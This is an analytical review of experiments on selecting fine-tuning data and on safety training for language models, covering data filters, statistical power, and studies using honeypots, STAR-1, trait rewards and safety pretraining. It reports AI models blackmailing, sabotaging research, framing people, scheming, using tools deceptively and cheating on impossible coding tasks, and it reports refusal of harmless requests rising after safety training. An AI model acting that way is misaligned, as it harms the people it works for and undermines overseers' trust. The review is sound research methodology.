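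Their most successful method, RDS+, passes each example through a language model and records the internal numerical representation of every token. It averages these with more weight on later tokens, which have more of the text as context. If *h*ᵢ is the representation of token *i* in an example of *L* tokens, the example's vector is

*e* = Σ *w*ᵢ*h*ᵢ, with *w*ᵢ = *i*/(1 + 2 + … + *L*).

The researchers do the same for a few sample questions from the target task. They then cycle through these questions, each time adding the remaining training example whose vector is closest in direction to the question's vector, until the set is full.

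"Balanced" random selection in the table draws as equally as possible from each source in the pool. The columns with 10,000 examples show averages over seven models, each trained and tested on its own target task. The last column shows results for one model trained on a single set of 326,000 examples for all seven tasks.

| Selection | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
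|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Similarity, NV-Embed model | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| Similarity, GTR model | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

In every column, both perplexity methods and IFD scored lower than random selection, while RDS+ scored higher, by up to 9.4 points over balanced random selection. In each of Xia and colleagues' settings, the five random draws differed by at most 2.4 points. Random variation in Llama-2 could be larger, but it is unlikely to explain a 9-point gap.

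The result also depends on the kind of random control. Selection with NV-Embed, a model trained to represent texts by their meaning, beats plain random selection of 326,000 examples but loses to random selection balanced across sources. Most of the pool comes from two sources, so a method can beat a plain random draw just by using less of them. A balanced control largely rules out that explanation.

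RDS+ measures relevance to a target rather than quality. When Ivison and colleagues replaced the sample questions with ordinary conversations from WildChat, the average fell from 50.9 to 47.8, barely above balanced random selection. Questions from Arena Hard, a set of demanding user prompts, gave 50.4. On another pool, with Llama-3.1-8B and 939,000 selected examples, Arena Hard questions gave 67.3, while random selection gave 74.6. The model trained on the Arena Hard selection had the best chat score, but its scores on multilingual questions and reading comprehension fell by more than 20 points.

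Scoring a large pool also takes a lot of computation. Ivison and colleagues estimate that scoring all 5.8 million examples with RDS+ takes nearly 200 times as much computation as training on 10,000 of them. They found that scoring justified this extra computation only when they selected about 326,000 examples or more. Below that, using the same computation to train on additional random data gave better results.

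### Filters for reasoning data

Filtering by difficulty has worked well for data that teach models to reason. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on questions in mathematics, programming and science. For each version of the data, they produced 31,600 examples, usually with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them.

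Two ways of choosing questions worked better than filters borrowed from pretraining, which rely on text similarity or a simple classifier. One had a language model label each question's difficulty, and the other used the length of a model's response to the question. But questions that get long responses from one model probably get long answers from DeepSeek-R1 too, so the arms that selected questions by response length may have trained on more tokens, which could explain part of their advantage.

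Guha and colleagues tried numerous ways to verify or filter answers, and none gave a significant improvement. An earlier dataset from the same project had used answer matching and unit tests to discard wrong solutions in mathematics and programming. Seegmiller and colleagues' same-size comparison of mathematics problems also suggested that filtering answers does not help.

### Why the results disagree

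Alpaca contained many bad responses. One classified a banana as "Animal: No, it's a vegetable", and others were blank. Filtering can help more with such a pool than with one already cleaned. In the previous section's simple model, keeping the top 20% raised quality and length by 0.81 each. If earlier cleaning has halved the standard deviation of quality, the same filter selects mostly for length, raising quality by only 0.23 and length by 0.93.

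A cleaner pool doesn't completely remove the benefit of filtering. Chen and colleagues also filtered a version of Alpaca with responses from GPT-4, a much stronger model, and training on the filtered data still beat training on a random selection. GPT-4 also judged that comparison, so bias toward its own style might have affected the outcome.

Large pools cause a different problem because they usually mix many sources. Ivison and colleagues found that selecting by perplexity and by IFD each favoured particular sources, which helped with some tasks and hurt others. The model trained on 326,000 examples chosen by IFD had one of the best chat scores, but it scored 17.0 on a reading test, while the model trained on a balanced random selection scored 87.9. Without that test, the IFD model would trail the balanced random one by an average of 1.9 points instead of 11.8.

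The smaller the fraction of the pool a filter keeps, the more strongly it selects for whatever its score measures. Selecting 10,000 examples from 200,000 keeps the top 5%, while selecting 10,000 from 5.8 million keeps the top 0.17%. If scores are normally distributed, the kept examples average 2.1 standard deviations above the mean in the smaller pool and 3.2 in the larger one. Moving to the larger pool raised the average for RDS+ from 46.4 to 50.5 but lowered it for the highest-perplexity method from 34.2 to 30.4. Even a good filter has little room to beat a random draw if it keeps two-thirds of the pool, as with Dolly.

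The number of examples also affects how often the model repeats them. The same-size comparisons here mostly avoid this problem by giving both arms the same number of passes, but they do not equalise tokens. In Xia and colleagues' study, choosing the longest examples from each cluster beat all five random draws on both pools with Llama-3, but it also gave that model more text to learn from. It had no such advantage with Qwen2, so extra tokens don't always help.

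Useful examples are easier to identify when the task is narrower. RDS+ used sample questions from the tests themselves, and Guha and colleagues wanted better scores in three kinds of reasoning. Guha and colleagues also found that questions from the best one or two sources worked better than a mixture of eight or sixteen. Their sources differed greatly in value. Among sources of programming questions, the best gave an average of 27.5 on coding benchmarks, while the lowest-ranked gave 7.0. When most sources are poor for the task, adding more of them lowers the average quality, so this finding does not necessarily contradict Xia and colleagues' preference for diversity. A developer who wants one model to chat, follow instructions and solve problems has more to lose from a narrow selection.

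The reasoning experiments don't support the idea that filters work best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics. A correct answer to an easy problem may teach a capable model very little. A long solution may contain many useful steps even if it has a mistake at the end. Checking may also remove the harder problems, as Seegmiller and colleagues pointed out. These explanations are plausible, but neither study isolated them.

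### How many runs a verdict needs

When a researcher trains one model on filtered data and another on random data, the difference between their scores is partly due to chance. The random sample may happen to be unusually good, and the training seeds or test questions may favour one model. Rating the data again would also produce a somewhat different filtered set. Retraining on the same random sample with new seeds measures only the variation due to training. The researcher also has to draw new random samples to find out how random selection performs in general.

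With five random runs and one filtered run, the strongest possible result is that the filtered run comes first of six. If selection made no difference, this would happen one time in six, so the one-sided p-value (the chance of a result at least this favourable when there is no real effect) can't be lower than 0.17. For *m* filtered and *n* random runs, the lowest p-value that a ranking can give is

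*p*(min) = *m*!*n*!/(*m* + *n*)!

With one filtered run, the researcher would need 19 random runs to reach the usual 0.05 threshold. With two filtered runs, five random runs are enough (p = 0.048), and three runs of each kind give exactly 0.05.

Xia and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney U test to compare one selected run with five random ones. No p-value was below 0.05, and they concluded that no method did better than random selection. Ranking one run against five can only give p-values that are multiples of one sixth. They could report other values because their observations were benchmark scores, not training runs. For Llama-3 on OpenHermes, ranking each method's six scores and their average against the 35 corresponding numbers from the random runs reproduces all six published p-values.

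This test has very little power, because it ranks a GSM8K score against scores from easier and harder benchmarks. If a method beat the best of the five random runs by a full point on every benchmark, its IFEval scores would still rank below almost every random run's BBH score, and the p-value would be about 0.13. The seven numbers also come from one model, and one of them is the average of the others, so they are not independent. A developer can learn almost nothing about whether a method works from a high p-value on this test, and the count of wins and losses is better evidence.

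If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a test that uses the size of the gap can extract more information from the same runs. For Llama-3 on OpenHermes, the five random averages have a mean of 53.0 and a standard deviation of 0.92. A single new run would have to beat that mean by about 2.2 points to reach a one-sided p-value of 0.05, so a method that added one point would usually miss the threshold. Across both models and both pools, 2 of the 24 results clear the threshold for their setting (ZIP and cross-entropy, both with Qwen2 on WildChat), and chance alone would produce about one.

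Safety tests have the same problem, since papers often give error bars for the test prompts but not for training. Suppose a laboratory trains one model on random safety conversations and another on an equal number of filtered ones, then tests each on 300 prompts. The first fails 20% of the time and the second 13%. The standard error from the prompts is

√[0.20 × 0.80/300 + 0.13 × 0.87/300] = 3.0 percentage points,

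so the gap of 7 points is 2.3 standard errors, which most readers would accept as real. But suppose earlier experiments show that retraining with a new seed changes the failure rate with a standard deviation of 3 points. Each arm adds its own seed variation, and the standard error becomes

√(3.0² + 3² + 3²) = 5.2 points.

The same gap is now only 1.3 standard errors. A gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur almost one time in five if the two datasets were equally good.

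Adding prompts alone can't solve this. The table shows how many standard errors the 7-point gap would represent with more prompts, more training runs, or both. The figures are calculated for runs that all use the same prompts, so additional runs reduce only the seed variation.

| Training runs per arm | 300 prompts | 1,200 prompts | Unlimited prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.34 | 1.55 | 1.65 |
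| 2 | 1.65 | 2.08 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 2.43 | 2.86 |
| 6 | 2.01 | 3.05 | 4.04 |

With one run per arm, the gap never reaches two standard errors, however many prompts the laboratory writes. Reaching that level takes six runs per arm with 300 prompts, or two runs per arm with 1,200. These figures hold only if the laboratory knows the seed variation in advance. If it has to estimate the variation from two runs per arm, the usual 5% threshold rises from about 2 standard errors to more than 4.

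Trying several filters makes it more likely that one will beat the random draws by chance. Suppose a researcher tests six filters once each against five random draws, and none has any effect. All eleven runs are then equally likely to score highest, so the chance that a filter beats every random draw is 6/11, or about 55%. If that happens and the researcher reports only the best filter, the paper will claim a gain that doesn't exist. To guard against this, the researcher can train with the winning filter again using new seeds and compare the results with new random draws.

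## Safety conversations in fine-tuning

Most of the comparisons so far tested filters on general data. With safety conversations, researchers also have to find out whether the content has any effect of its own. Anthropic's chat experiments are directly relevant because they include several datasets that differ mainly in how the assistant's responses were written.

### Correct behaviour and the reasons for it

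Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in honeypots, which are fictional scenarios that offer an AI agent an unethical way to achieve its goal. Their main measure used three honeypots, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model's misalignment rate averaged 22% across the three.

The researchers first tried the most direct remedy. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the tests, sampled responses to them, and used a judge model to keep the transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 of these transcripts (30 million tokens) lowered the rate only to 15%.

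Selecting transcripts with a preference model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think this model was about as confused as Claude over how an assistant should behave in a honeypot. If so, filtering with it couldn't correct that confusion.

For the next version, the researchers sampled responses with a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) about values such as honesty, transparency and deference to human decisions. They removed the prompt before training, so the model learned from the responses without seeing the instructions. The judge again discarded any transcript in which the assistant misbehaved. With the best set of instructions, the misalignment rate fell to about 3%.

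Both datasets therefore showed only correct behaviour in the same kind of scenario. The responses written with added instructions were more likely to discuss the assistant's ethical obligations, while the others often passed over the unethical option. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that examples of good reasoning teach more than examples of good behaviour alone. (They had turned off the model's private reasoning, so "reasoning" here means the explanation in the visible response.)

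### What equal numbers of transcripts rule out

The researchers repeated some of these measurements with 8,000 transcripts in every dataset and found similar results, so the number of examples does not explain the gap between 15% and 3%. If the batch size and number of passes were also the same, the number of training steps does not explain it either.

The comparison doesn't rule out response length as an explanation. The 10,000 transcripts total 30 million tokens, an average of 3,000 each, and much of that may be the scenario, with its emails and instructions. Suppose the scenario takes up 2,400 tokens, and the added instructions lengthen the average response from 600 tokens to 900. The transcripts would then be only 10% longer, but they would contain 50% more response text for the model to learn from. A researcher could check whether length matters by cutting both datasets to the same number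 of response tokens, or by asking for longer responses that discuss the practical side of the task instead of the ethics.

The judge may also have removed different scenarios from the two datasets. Suppose the researchers start with 12,000 scenarios, and the assistant misbehaves in 22% of them without the added instructions and in 5% with them. The judge keeps 9,360 transcripts in the first case and 11,400 in the second. If every scenario that passes without the instructions also passes with them, the second dataset has 2,040 scenarios that the first lacks, and these are the most likely to make the assistant misbehave. Drawing 8,000 transcripts at random from each dataset would make them the same size, but about 18% of the second sample would still come from those 2,040 scenarios. The researchers can fix this by keeping only the scenarios for which both versions passed.

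Using equal numbers of examples also doesn't control for variation between training seeds, although it would take more variation to produce a 12-point gap than most of the differences in the previous section.

More data also helped. Increasing the better transcripts from about 29 million tokens to about 85 million lowered the rate from 3% to around 1%. That is a drop of only about two percentage points, but it removed about two-thirds of the remaining failures. Adding the ethical instructions had removed four-fifths of failures, lowering the rate from 15% to 3%. The content of the responses clearly mattered when the number of transcripts was fixed, but these results don't show that volume was unimportant.

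### Removing one step from the pipeline

Training on near-copies of a test can teach a model to recognise the test. Kutasov and colleagues therefore also trained on "difficult advice", the conversations about ethical dilemmas described at the start. In these, the user faces the dilemma, and the assistant has no tools and takes no action. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. Claude explains the considerations but lets the people responsible for the grid choose the threshold.

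| Extra training data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Honeypots, correct behaviour (30M tokens) | 15% |
| Honeypots, responses written with ethical instructions (about 29M) | about 3% |
| The same kind of data (about 85M) | about 1% |
| Difficult advice (3M) | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, without rewriting the user's message | 2% |
| Difficult advice, without the final rewrite of the answer | 19% |

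Training on three million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of honeypots, which Kutasov and colleagues describe as a 28-fold gain in efficiency. That figure covers only training tokens, and each token of advice took more work to produce because the text was repeatedly drafted and rewritten. The two datasets also differ in topic, format and pipeline, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference made the advice so effective.

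The last row of the table is much more informative, because removing one step changes far less than adding a whole dataset. The arms with and without the final rewrite have the same user messages, kind of dilemma and author, and presumably about the same number of conversations. The arm without the rewrite therefore controls for data volume, topic and authorship together, which is hard to do any other way.

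That control reached 19%, only 3 points below the untreated model. When the final rewrite is missing, what the control shares with the full dataset, including the extra training, accounts for at most a small part of the gain. Adding the rewrite lowers the rate by another 18 points. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the text in both arms and was also the model being trained, so the advice did not work by passing on a stronger model's abilities.

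This is the best evidence in the study that a safety gain came from the content of the responses, but it doesn't show which change to them was responsible. Rewriting the answers to fit the constitution may improve their ethical reasoning, but it may also make them longer, more polished or closer to the constitution's wording. Another arm could have Claude rewrite each answer for clarity, at the same length, without the constitution. If that model also stayed near 19%, polish would not explain the gain.

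How much a step helps also depends on the rest of the pipeline. Claude had already written the first drafts of the advice with added instructions. Such instructions were enough to reach 3% with honeypot data, but reaching 3% with the advice data also required the rewrite.

Removing the rewrite of the user's messages instead gave 2%, which Kutasov and colleagues report is within the error bars of the full pipeline. But a model at 1% has little room to improve, so the step could still matter on a harder test.

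Low rates also make ratios unreliable. Kutasov and colleagues credit the final rewrite with a 19-fold reduction. If they had tested each model 300 times, a 1% rate would mean three failures, and the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 0.2% to 2.9%. The reduction could then be from 6-fold to 90-fold. The 18-point difference is safer to quote.

The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. It did better than the models trained on roughly 30 and 85 million tokens of honeypots, and Kutasov and colleagues report that direct training on honeypot-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment on these held-out measures. Matching the number of transcripts helped to establish why the honeypot score improved, but a gain that remains after matching can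 still be limited to scenarios like those in the training data. Only tests unlike that data could show whether the model had learned anything more general.

A model could also get a perfect honeypot score by refusing to do anything. The results for the chat datasets are misalignment rates and assessment scores, which don't show whether the models became less useful. In one published response, the trained model considers blackmail, rejects it and decides to carry out its legitimate instructions. This is encouraging, but one response isn't enough to show that the model remained helpful.

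### A thousand selected examples

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, relied much more heavily on a quality score. They wanted a small dataset that would improve the safety of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. GPT-4o assigned each request to one or more of eight categories, such as privacy or self-harm. For each request, DeepSeek-R1 then wrote a chain of thought and an answer with the matching safety policy in its prompt.

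GPT-4o scored every result from 0 to 10 on safety, use of the relevant policy, and soundness of reasoning. Only 2,368 examples, or 5.8% of the pool, got full marks on all three. The last step balanced these across categories and sources. If *p*ₛ is the share of the current set that comes from an example's source, and *p*_c is the share in its category, the example's discard score is

*P*(discard) = *p*ₛ × *p*_c

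when both shares are at least average, and 0 otherwise. The researchers repeatedly removed the example with the highest discard score until 1,000 were left.

The study fine-tuned five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all of which had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Each run made five passes over the data, or 40 steps. The safety rate is the share of responses that a classifier, Llama Guard, labels safe, averaged over four sets of harmful requests. Across the five models, it rose by an average of 40 percentage points. The smallest model went from 35.8% to 90.3%, and the largest from 68.4% to 96.1%. Average scores on mathematics, coding and science fell by 1.1 points.

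These figures compare each fine-tuned model with the same model before any fine-tuning, so they include the effect of extra training. No model was trained on 1,000 ordinary conversations from DeepSeek-R1 as a control. The two smallest Qwen models were also trained on other safety data, which allows the effects to be partly separated. This data included SafeChain, an earlier collection of 40,000 safety examples with reasoning, and a "medium" set of 1,000 examples from the STAR-1 pool with an average score of 7.7.

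| Training data | Safety rate, 1.5B | Safety rate, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 45.4% |
| SafeChain, 1,000 random examples | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| STAR-1 pool, 1,000 medium-scoring | 76.0% | 83.9% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 high-scoring | 90.3% | 93.3% |

A thousand safety conversations drawn at random from SafeChain, the same number as in STAR-1, produced about half of STAR-1's improvement, 30 of 54 points for the smaller model and 22 of 48 for the larger. Moving from SafeChain to the medium-scoring STAR-1 examples added 10 points for the smaller model and 17 for the larger. Wang, Tu and colleagues credit the explicit use of safety policies, but SafeChain and STAR-1 also differ in their requests and in how their responses were produced.

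High-scoring examples beat medium-scoring ones by 14 and 9 points. With 1,033 test prompts in all, the choice of prompts alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large. But the researchers chose the medium set for its lower scores, so it isn't a random control of the same size. The comparison shows only that GPT-4o's score is somewhat related to safety.

Adding the missing random arm could change the conclusion a good deal. An example that scored 10, 10 and 9 failed the filter, so most of the pool may be nearly perfect examples. In that case, a random thousand would do almost as well as the selected thousand, and the medium set would be unusually poor. If the pool's average is instead close to 7.7, the medium set may be a fair substitute for a random draw. The researchers had already generated and scored the whole pool, so the extra arm would have required only a short training run.

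The size comparison has a similar gap. Forty times as much SafeChain data raised safety by only 5.2 and 3.5 points, which is good evidence that more SafeChain examples add little. STAR-1's 1,000 examples also beat all 40,000 from SafeChain. Neither result establishes that a small selection from STAR-1's pool is better than the entire pool, because no model was trained on all 40,961 examples in the pool, or even on the 2,368 that received full marks.

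Another ablation kept the requests and final answers but removed the chains of thought.

| Starting model | With reasoning | Answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, Qwen 1.5B | 90.3% | 54.1% |
| Reasoning model, Qwen 7B | 93.3% | 79.2% |
| Reasoning model, Llama 8B | 94.6% | 89.5% |
| Ordinary chat model, Qwen 1.5B | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Ordinary chat model, Qwen 7B | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Ordinary chat model, Llama 8B | 91.4% | 97.7% |

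Both arms had the same number of examples and training steps, but the answers-only arm had far less text to learn from. The top three rows alone could mean either that safety reasoning helps or that more response tokens help. The second explanation is less likely because the ordinary chat models in the bottom three rows did slightly better with the shorter data. Wang, Tu and colleagues suggest that each kind of model learns best from responses in its usual format. A reasoning model still thinks before answering in the tests, but training on answers alone gives it no practice in applying a policy while it thinks.

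The tests were also fairly close to the training data. Every request in the training data and the four safety tests was harmful. WildJailbreak, the largest source for the pool, also supplied one of the four test sets, although the researchers removed training requests that closely resembled test questions. The results show that the models refuse harmful requests much more often, including many written to get around their safeguards. They are weaker evidence of how the models would act as agents in a honeypot.

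### More refusals than intended

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety rate from Llama Guard. The concern that more safety examples can lead to more unwanted refusals goes back at least to *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), an early study of safety examples in instruction tuning. Two of its sets of harmful requests later became part of the STAR-1 pool.

Wang, Tu and colleagues checked for this problem with XSTest, a benchmark of borderline questions that a model might wrongly refuse. They counted a partial refusal as half a success:

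score = (full answers + 0.5 × partial refusals) / all questions.

Two STAR-1 models averaged 68.9% on XSTest, losing almost a third of the available points by refusing harmless requests. To reduce these refusals, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the 1,000 harmful requests as harmless ones with a similar structure. DeepSeek-R1 answered them, and a filter left 915 examples. Adding all 915 to the training data raised the XSTest score to 78.1% but lowered the safety rate from 94.0% to 90.3%.

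The enlarged dataset has nearly twice as many examples, and the same model wrote the answers. If STAR-1's safety gain had come mostly from the amount of training, the extra 915 examples should have preserved or increased it. The safety rate fell instead, which suggests that the balance between refusals and answers strongly influences both scores. But a rate of 94% leaves little room for improvement, so a small benefit from volume might not have been visible.

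This experiment varied the number of harmless examples and kept the harmful ones fixed, so it doesn't measure how refusals grow as harmful examples are added. The researchers had enough data to test that, since 2,368 harmful examples received full marks. Using 1,915 of them to train a model would have matched the size of the enlarged dataset. Comparing that model's XSTest score with the original 68.9% would show the effect of more refusals, and comparing it with 78.1% would show the effect of the mixture at equal size.

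### Replacing part of the reinforcement-learning data

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, so a gain can't come from imitating another author's style. The extra scenarios still take up training time, and researchers need to decide how to use that time in the baseline run.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) generated conversations to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and fair treatment of different parties. The conversations covered 12 subjects, and each came with criteria for a good response, on which the reward was based. One model trained on a mixture of 5% these conversations and 95% standard reinforcement-learning data. The baseline started from the same point and used the same amount of computation, but received more standard data in place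 of the 5%.

This is a volume control, so the length of training can't explain the difference. The trait model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations of safety, honesty, health advice and related behaviour, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for testing many outcomes, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant. On the 16 evaluations that used data from real ChatGPT-style production traffic, the average gain was 3.6 points.

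A second control kept the trait conversations but replaced their reward with a general one for helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly over the baseline on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait model improved significantly on seven. The gain therefore came from what the model was rewarded for doing in the conversations, rather than from the conversations alone, their subjects or their share of the mixture.

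The trait reward used criteria written for each conversation, while the helpfulness reward was generic, so the control leaves one alternative explanation open. Specific criteria may give the model a clearer training signal regardless of their subject. Another arm could test this with equally detailed criteria for something unrelated to safety, such as how well each response is organised.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also varied the subjects covered by the trait data. A model whose trait data covered only health improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, with large gains on some unrelated to health. Its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400 on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Its gain on a general misalignment test, from 0.840 to 0.877, could easily be due to chance. Another model, trained without any health or science conversations, improved on health evaluations.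 Overlap in subject matter between training and tests is therefore unlikely to explain the main result.

The error bars in these comparisons reflect the choice of test samples, not the variation between training runs. The 53 evaluations don't fully make up for this, because they all compare the same two models. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that scores on different alignment evaluations tend to rise and fall together, so one unusually good or bad run could change many results at once. The additional arms help, because three models trained with trait rewards did better than the baseline and the model with the general reward did not. But even if all three ranked above the other two on the same evaluation, the lowest possible p-value from a rank test would be 3!2!/5!, or 0.1.

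The capability scores are another reason for caution. The trait model scored 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, compared with 23.4% for the baseline. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 76.2% compared with 71.5%. These figures support the paper's claim that trait training did not harm capabilities, but a 7-point gain in software engineering is surprising when only 5% of the data changed. The traits may encourage more careful work in general, or the baseline run may have been weaker for some other reason. If the baseline was weaker, part of the safety gain would have the same cause.

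### Refusals after trait training

Trait training also made the model refuse more often. Across the alignment evaluations, its refusal rate was 23.9%, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday conversations, the rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, which is still low but nearly double.

To find out whether refusals explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the two models only on prompts that neither had refused. The trait model scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, and its average gain across all 20 was 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, seven of the evaluations measured the same traits the model was trained on, and the average gain on those was 0.199. Gains on the other 13 averaged 0.061 and varied widely.

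| Evaluation | Refusals, baseline | Refusals, trait model | Score change where neither refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | 3.4% | 1.7% | +0.218 |
| Emotional reliance | 7.0% | 40.0% | +0.126 |
| Deceptive tool use | 14.5% | 30.6% | +0.072 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behaviour rules | 13.5% | 24.1% | +0.016 |
| Scheming | 27.3% | 37.4% | +0.002 |
| Deception in the chain of thought | 11.5% | 17.7% | −0.003 |

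Refusals can't explain the coding result, since the trait model refused less often there and still cheated less. For scheming and deception in the chain of thought, the models performed about the same when both responded, so any overall gain on those tests may come largely from refusing more. Such refusals may be appropriate, as many of the prompts ask for harmful behaviour, but they don't show that the model is more honest when it does respond.

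Leaving out refused prompts also changes the test. Only the prompts that neither model refused remain, and they may be easier than the rest. A model that now refuses the hardest requests could therefore be safer overall without doing any better on the remaining prompts. A fuller check would have people judge whether each refusal was warranted and would report the number of warranted refusals separately.

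### A matched test and an unmatched one

Jagadeesh and colleagues then tested whether the gains would persist when a prompt told the models to give bad medical advice. The baseline was again the model with equal computation and standard data. Its average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336, about half as much. Both models improved by about the same amount when a prompt asked for careful advice, so the trait model had not simply become less responsive to instructions.

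For harmful fine-tuning, Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced the baseline with a model from before any reinforcement learning. They trained this model and the trait model on bad medical advice. On three evaluations unrelated to health, the trait model's scores fell by an average of 0.10, while the other model's fell by 0.36. The difference might come from the trait rewards or equally from the 95% of reinforcement learning that used standard data. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison can't separate the two. To do so, they would need to give the same harmful fine-tuning to the baseline they had already trained for the other experiments.

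## Safety documents in pretraining and midtraining

Safety training can use stories, news reports and essays about AI systems that behave well, as well as conversations. Web text already contains a lot of writing about AI, some of it about machines that deceive people or resist being shut down. According to the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis, a model learns from this writing how AI systems behave, and then behaves the same way when a prompt describes it as an AI. If that is right, training on documents about well-behaved AI systems should make the model safer.

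Extra training data can again confound tests of this claim. Safety conversations are usually mixed with other conversations in a fine-tuning stage that the baseline also has. Safety documents often get a separate stage that the baseline skips, so the two models differ in the amount of training and the type of text as well as in what the documents say. Studies vary widely in how much they control for these differences.

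### Stories compared with a skipped stage

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that Claude Sonnet 4 treated the honeypots as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters often do in fiction. In the research sabotage test, the model misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests its safety training was tied to the character of Claude rather than to AI systems in general.

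Researchers prompted a pretrained model to write stories about AI systems that follow Claude's constitution. The stories did not target blackmail or the other honeypot situations. The researchers trained a base model (one that has had only pretraining) on 14 million tokens of these stories, then fine-tuned it on a general set of chat transcripts. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less often than a baseline that had the same fine-tuning but no training on the stories.

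This experiment doesn't control for the amount of training data, because no arm trained on 14 million tokens of other text. Extra training alone is unlikely to explain the result, since pretraining corpora run to trillions of tokens. But the comparison can't show whether the stories had to be about AI. Training on an equal amount of stories about honest human characters would test that, and training on ordinary fiction would test whether any stories have the same effect just before fine-tuning.

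A larger experiment has the same problem. The researchers generated over 300 million tokens of documents about the constitution, including some stories, and the blackmail rate fell from over 60% to 25%. It was still falling at 350 million tokens. All the models had the same chat fine-tuning, but those with more documents also trained for longer, so the trend doesn't show how much of the drop came from the documents' content and how much from the extra training.

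In another experiment, both arms trained on existing sets of documents, and one also trained on about 12,000 new stories, or 30 million tokens. In these stories, AI characters set healthy boundaries, manage self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations. Adding the stories reduced blackmail and other honeypot misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

The story arm still had 30 million more tokens, and more of the old documents would probably have helped too. If the blackmail rate had fallen by the same proportion with every 30 million tokens on its way from 60% to 25%, each addition would have cut it by about 8%. The stories did better than that, although the first few tens of millions of tokens may well have a larger effect than later ones. Replacing 30 million tokens of the old documents with stories would have kept the total fixed. Kutasov and colleagues think the stories' psychological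 themes matter, but they are unsure, and any stories about kind and ethical AI systems might be enough.

Some of their other comparisons control for more variables. In one, they converted each set of documents into chat data by having Claude write a question for each document and using a lightly rephrased version of the document as the answer. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and invented less about it than models trained on the chat version, though the gap was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers also compared several types of document and found that those resembling ordinary web writing reduced misalignment the most. Every model in that comparison went through a document stage, so having one can't explain the differences.

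The benefit also lasted through reinforcement learning. A smaller Claude model trained on constitution documents stayed ahead of one that had the same fine-tuning but no documents, although the baseline again had less training.

### Components added one after another

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, added several kinds of safety text to the pretraining of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Most of this text dealt with harmful subjects and how to respond to them, rather than telling stories about AI. They first scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). For text that scored 1 to 3, a language model wrote a version in an educational style. It turned text that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then rewrote those dialogues as moral lessons in the form of web articles.

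After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned all the models for safety and then on GSM8K, a set of math problems. The problems are harmless, but training on them makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The researchers then measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model carried out.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | Change from the row above |
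|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Plus moral lessons | 23.0% | −2.1 |

Maini and colleagues say the moral lessons gave the largest gain, but the lessons produced the smallest of the three reductions. This is true whether the final rate is 20.0%, as in the paper's text, or 23.0%, as in its chart. The order of the additions may explain the small reduction. The lessons were rewritten versions of the refusal dialogues, so a model already trained on the dialogues had less left to learn from the lessons. The researchers might have measured a larger reduction from the lessons if they had added them first.

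The models shared the same basic training settings, but it is unclear from the account of the ablation whether every arm trained on the same number of tokens. If they did, each new component displaced other text; if not, the later arms trained for longer, possibly much longer, since the rewritten text alone came to over 100 billion tokens. The same uncertainty affects the surprising result in the second row. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never exposed to unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it, but the model may also have done worse because removing so much text left it with a smaller or more repetitive corpus.

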